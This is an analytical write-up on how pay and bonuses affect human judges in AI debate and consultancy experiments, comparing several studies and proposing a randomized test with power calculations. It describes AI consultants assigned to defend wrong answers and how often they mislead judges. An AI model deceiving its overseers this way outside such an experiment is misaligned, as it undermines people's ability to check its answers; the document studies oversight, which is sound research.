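| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Not reported | Up to $0.60 gained or lost, depending on confidence | Bonus shown after each question | 78% to 83% with arguments, leaving out abstentions |
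| Bowman and colleagues | At least $20 an hour | None | Training by the hiring company | Up to 36 points higher with an AI assistant |
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly | Leaderboard points | Correct answer after each session, and group reviews | 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | – | – | Training before the test | 88% in debate, 78% in consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Average of £16.93 an hour for debate, £11.48 for consultancy | None reported, though some people received unexplained bonuses | None reported | 58% after debate, 49% after consultancy |

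Judges in the single-turn study earned 40 cents for each correct answer and got about 71% right, while judges who competed only for leaderboard points got 84% right in debates. This difference is weak evidence that money makes judges worse, because the studies also differed in almost everything else that could affect accuracy.

### Why the differences cannot be credited to pay

Judges in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues could look at the story, while those in the studies by Michael and Khan could see only what the debaters quoted. Debaters probably matter less to a judge who can skim the source. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the judges had different access to the story and the questions were selected differently. Their judges could also question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked.

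The judges' starting accuracy also differed. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. The people Carro and colleagues assigned to read debates were right 41% of the time beforehand, so reaching 58% was a large improvement. Without help, the participants included in Bowman and colleagues' results averaged 57% on specialist exam questions and 49% on timed reading questions. Their AI assistant made mistakes but was not assigned to defend wrong answers, so their improvement is weak evidence about resistance to persuasion.

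An adviser's skill can greatly affect how often judges are fooled, even when the judges' pay stays the same. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who defended wrong answers fooled the judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, fooled them only 13% of the time. In both cases, the judges were paid hourly and the stories came from the same collection. Newer models may be much more persuasive than GPT-4, so repeating the study with identical pay could produce a very different result.

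Judges' prior knowledge also matters. Carro and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, in which people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved judges' accuracy less in that study, but they were more accurate to begin with. They may also have held firmer opinions, since those topics are more familiar than quantum computers.

Accuracy can vary a lot between judges for reasons other than pay, since it varies even among AI judges, which don't work for money. Carro and colleagues gave debates on the same set of claims to several AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

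Comparisons within a study are safer. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour for both debate and consultancy, so pay cannot explain the ten-point difference between the two. But with only 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the true difference could plausibly be from almost nothing to about 21 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, when the judges had more experience of debates. The difference remained statistically significant, but only barely, after the researchers adjusted for changes in who was judging.

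Khan and colleagues, who used AI models as the debaters and consultants, also found a ten-point advantage for debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate judges' final accuracy was nine points higher, but with groups of about 90 and 80 people, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. The similar gaps are encouraging for debate. They don't show that pay is unimportant, because a bonus could raise accuracy equally under both procedures and leave the gap unchanged.

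### Different hourly pay for the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues paid average hourly rates that varied from £10.40 to £19.63 between experiments, but they did not set out to test the effect of pay. They adjusted the rates as they learned how long the tasks took, and to encourage people to turn up on time for group sessions.

In three of the experiments, participants first read the same kind of debate and answered a question about the claims it covered. One experiment ended there, while in the others participants then discussed the claims, either with other people or with two AI models. The table shows participants' accuracy before any discussion.

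| Experiment | Average hourly pay | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | £16.93 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | £17.50 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | £10.40 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The group with the lowest hourly pay improved least, gaining about 4 percentage points compared with an average of 13 in the other two groups. This is consistent with better-paid judges reading more carefully, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

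Average hourly pay is also a poor measure of incentive. If everyone receives the same amount for a task, those who finish faster earn more per hour, so a high rate can mean that people hurried. The payment also covered the discussion, so the hourly rate depends partly on how long people talked after giving the answers in the table.

No accuracy bonus was reported for any of these participants. They may still have worried about losing their payment, which gave the crowdworkers studied by Ho and colleagues a reason to be careful. Carro and colleagues reviewed every submission by hand. They recruited about 690 people and excluded about a quarter, mostly for failing an attention check, for finishing too quickly, or to balance the number of people with each initial belief.

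The exclusions make careless judging look rarer than it was. They could also bias the comparison if one procedure was more tedious and caused more people to fail the check. A test of incentives should therefore report results for everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped paying attention.

### How judges reacted to arguments when accuracy paid

Some judges in the single-turn study tried to protect their bonus by ignoring the arguments. Parrish and colleagues asked 91 judges how they had used the arguments. Fifty-one said they had used them, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or after being misled, and the other answers were unclear. The judges who distrusted the arguments were no more accurate than the rest.

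A judge who can open the story and keeps losing 40 cents by trusting the wrong debater can sensibly ignore both debaters. But the judge then gets no help from the honest debater either. A judge who ignored both debaters and could not see the source would have to guess.

Judges still favored longer arguments despite the bonus. Each additional ten words in an argument raised the chance that judges would choose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and each additional quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favoring longer arguments did not make judges more accurate. Judges received feedback after every question, but an effect this small would be hard for one person to notice.

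### What the leaderboard did not prevent

Michael and colleagues rewarded honest confidence with leaderboard points based on a logarithmic score. Their judges were still overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. In debates between people, judges whose final confidence was 95% or higher were right 88% of the time.

The scoring rule penalized overconfidence heavily. A judge who says 99% but is right only 88% of the time scores an average of −0.81, while reporting 88% would score −0.53. The difference is larger than the penalty for five extra rounds. But the points had no cash value, and judges may not have known they were overconfident until they had seen many results.

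Judges in consultancy scored even worse, averaging −1.24, although they would have scored −1 by saying 50% at the start and leaving. The fee for continuing explains only some of this. Judges were right 74% of the time, and if they had always reported 74% confidence in their answers, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the fee. But they were sometimes very confident in wrong answers, and those mistakes lowered their scores by more than the consultancy raised them.

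Every judge was on the leaderboard, so we can't tell whether it reduced overconfidence. Carro and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100 and reported no reward for answering honestly. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Their confidence was therefore informative without a scoring rule, but too high.

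In that study, consultancy raised judges' confidence without improving their accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. After debates, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and 19 judges switched to the right answer while 4 switched away.

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues also stopped too soon. A quarter of the mistakes in debates came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Another 8% came when a judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. The round fee may have encouraged judges to stop early. But the researchers do not report how often judges stopped at the same points and were right, so early stopping may have caused fewer mistakes than these figures suggest.

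Michael and colleagues propose either requiring an extra round in these cases or increasing the reward for being correct. Paying judges a dollar per point would raise the value of accuracy and the fee for continuing in the same proportion. Judges would have more reason to spend time on another round, but the fee would still put them off when they expected to learn only a little. To change that, the researchers would have to reduce the fee relative to the rest of the score.

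### How many mistakes could closer attention prevent?

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both looked for likely causes of judges' mistakes. Their results give a rough upper limit on what a bonus could achieve by making judges more attentive.

In the first study, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of their mistakes in debates and 20% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found inattention in 25% of mistakes in debates and 11% in consultancies. Multiplying each share by the corresponding error rate gives the most that perfect attention could improve accuracy, assuming it corrected every one of these mistakes.

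| Study and procedure | Judgments that were wrong | Mistakes involving inattention | Largest possible gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 16% | 38% | 6 points |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 26% | 20% | 5 points |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 25% | 3 points |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 11% | 2 points |

With perfect attention, judges would reach about 90% accuracy in debates and 80% in consultancies. Most of the remaining consultancy mistakes happened because judges could not get the crucial evidence out of the consultant. This caused 52% of the mistakes in the first study and 74% in the second, or about 14% and 16% of all consultancies, several times as many as inattention did.

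The limit is approximate. The percentages for the first study are consistent with about 24 mistakes in debates and 25 in consultancies, so the 38% is probably nine cases. A mistake could also have several causes. A judge who overlooks an argument and is misled by a false intuition might still be wrong after reading everything twice. The researchers also knew the correct answers when they classified the mistakes, which makes an overlooked argument seem more obvious than it was to the judge.

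The benefit of a bonus could also be larger than the table suggests, because effort includes more than attention. A determined judge in the study by Michael and colleagues could keep asking questions, and careful questioning sometimes brought out the missing evidence. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, so their judges could ask better questions but not more.

But asking better questions takes skill. In review sessions, Michael and colleagues' judges worked out several ways to handle a consultant who might be hiding something. They could ask for longer versions of particular quotations, pick unexplored parts of the story at random, or describe how the other answer might be true and challenge the consultant to disprove it. A bonus gives judges a reason to look for such methods, but an hour of training could teach those methods directly.

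These judges were also a select group. In the first study, they included six members of the research team as well as the student debaters. Crowdworkers on flat pay would probably make more careless mistakes, so there would be more errors that a bonus could reduce. Such mistakes could also make up a much larger share of their errors.

The differences between judges in the first study suggest that the money could instead go toward picking and training good judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. All of them were paid by the hour. Luck partly explains the top records, since they were singled out for being the best, but picking and training good judges may still improve accuracy by more than the six points available from closer attention.

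### A test that could settle the question

To find out whether pay makes judges harder to mislead, researchers need to assign judges at random to different payment schemes. They also need to assign each consultant at random to the right or wrong answer. This gives four groups of judgments:

| | Consultant defends the right answer | Consultant defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Does the judge accept good advice? | Does the judge accept bad advice? |
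| Accuracy bonus | Does the judge still accept good advice? | Does the judge reject more bad advice? |

Testing whether a bonus improves judges' accuracy requires honest consultants as well as dishonest ones. In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were wrong 40% of the time when the consultant was dishonest, which implies about 12% when the consultant was honest. Suppose a bonus makes judges suspicious of everyone, and these figures change to 30% and 22%. Dishonest consultants would mislead judges less often, but the judges' overall accuracy would still be 74%.

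A bonus has to be large enough to justify the judge's extra time. If five more minutes of questioning would raise a judge's chance of being right by ten percentage points, and the judge values time at $20 an hour, those minutes cost the judge $1.67. They are worthwhile only if the bonus for a correct answer is at least $16.70. A study that found no effect from a 40-cent bonus would show only that 40 cents was too little.

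Average pay should be about the same in both groups, or the bonus group might work harder simply because the task pays more. With overall accuracy of 74%, researchers could pay one group a flat $15 per session and the other $2.50 plus $17 for a correct answer. They should guarantee the basic pay in both groups so that fear of rejection doesn't become an extra incentive to be accurate. Both groups should also get identical instructions about how to judge, unlike in the two-turn study.

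Judges should question a live consultant and decide when to stop. Using an AI model as the consultant, as in the experiments by Khan and Carro, makes hundreds of sessions affordable. The researchers should record how long judges spend, what they ask and which quotations they check. If the bonus has no effect on accuracy, these records would show whether judges ignored it or worked harder without success.

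The researchers should supervise the sessions and use a story or document that the judges have never seen. Judges without help can then do little better than guess, so there is less need for groups without an adviser than there would be with a general knowledge quiz.

The number of judgments depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 40% to 30% when the consultant is dishonest, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of independent judgments needed under each payment scheme is

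*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

The first bracket contains standard values for the 5% threshold and the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the final term is the square of the difference to be detected. With the same number of honest consultants, the whole experiment needs about 1,400 judgments, which would cost about $21,000 in pay.

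Existing experiments are much smaller. Michael and colleagues ran 96 human consultancies, and the consultant would have been dishonest in about 48 of them. With 48 such judgments under each payment scheme, researchers could reliably detect only a fall from 40% to about 15%.

If each judge completes several sessions, the judgments are no longer independent, because a gullible judge will tend to be wrong repeatedly. The required number then rises by a factor of

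1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of judgments per judge and *ρ* is the correlation between one judge's results. Suppose each judge faces five honest and five dishonest consultants, and the correlation is 0.1. The factor for the dishonest sessions is 1.4, so the researchers need about 494 of them under each scheme. They could get these from about 99 judges per scheme, or about 200 in all, instead of 1,400 people who each judge once. But they would have to pay for nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $30,000.

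The researchers should also spread the sessions over many questions. If only a few questions have wrong answers that are easy to defend, running hundreds of sessions on them would show how pay affects judges on those questions but little about how it affects them on others.

Even with 353 independent judgments per scheme, the test could miss the benefit of a bonus that prevented one mistake in every 20 sessions with a dishonest consultant. If the two groups made equally many mistakes, the range of plausible effects would extend about seven percentage points in either direction, which would rule out the ten-point improvement but not a five-point one.
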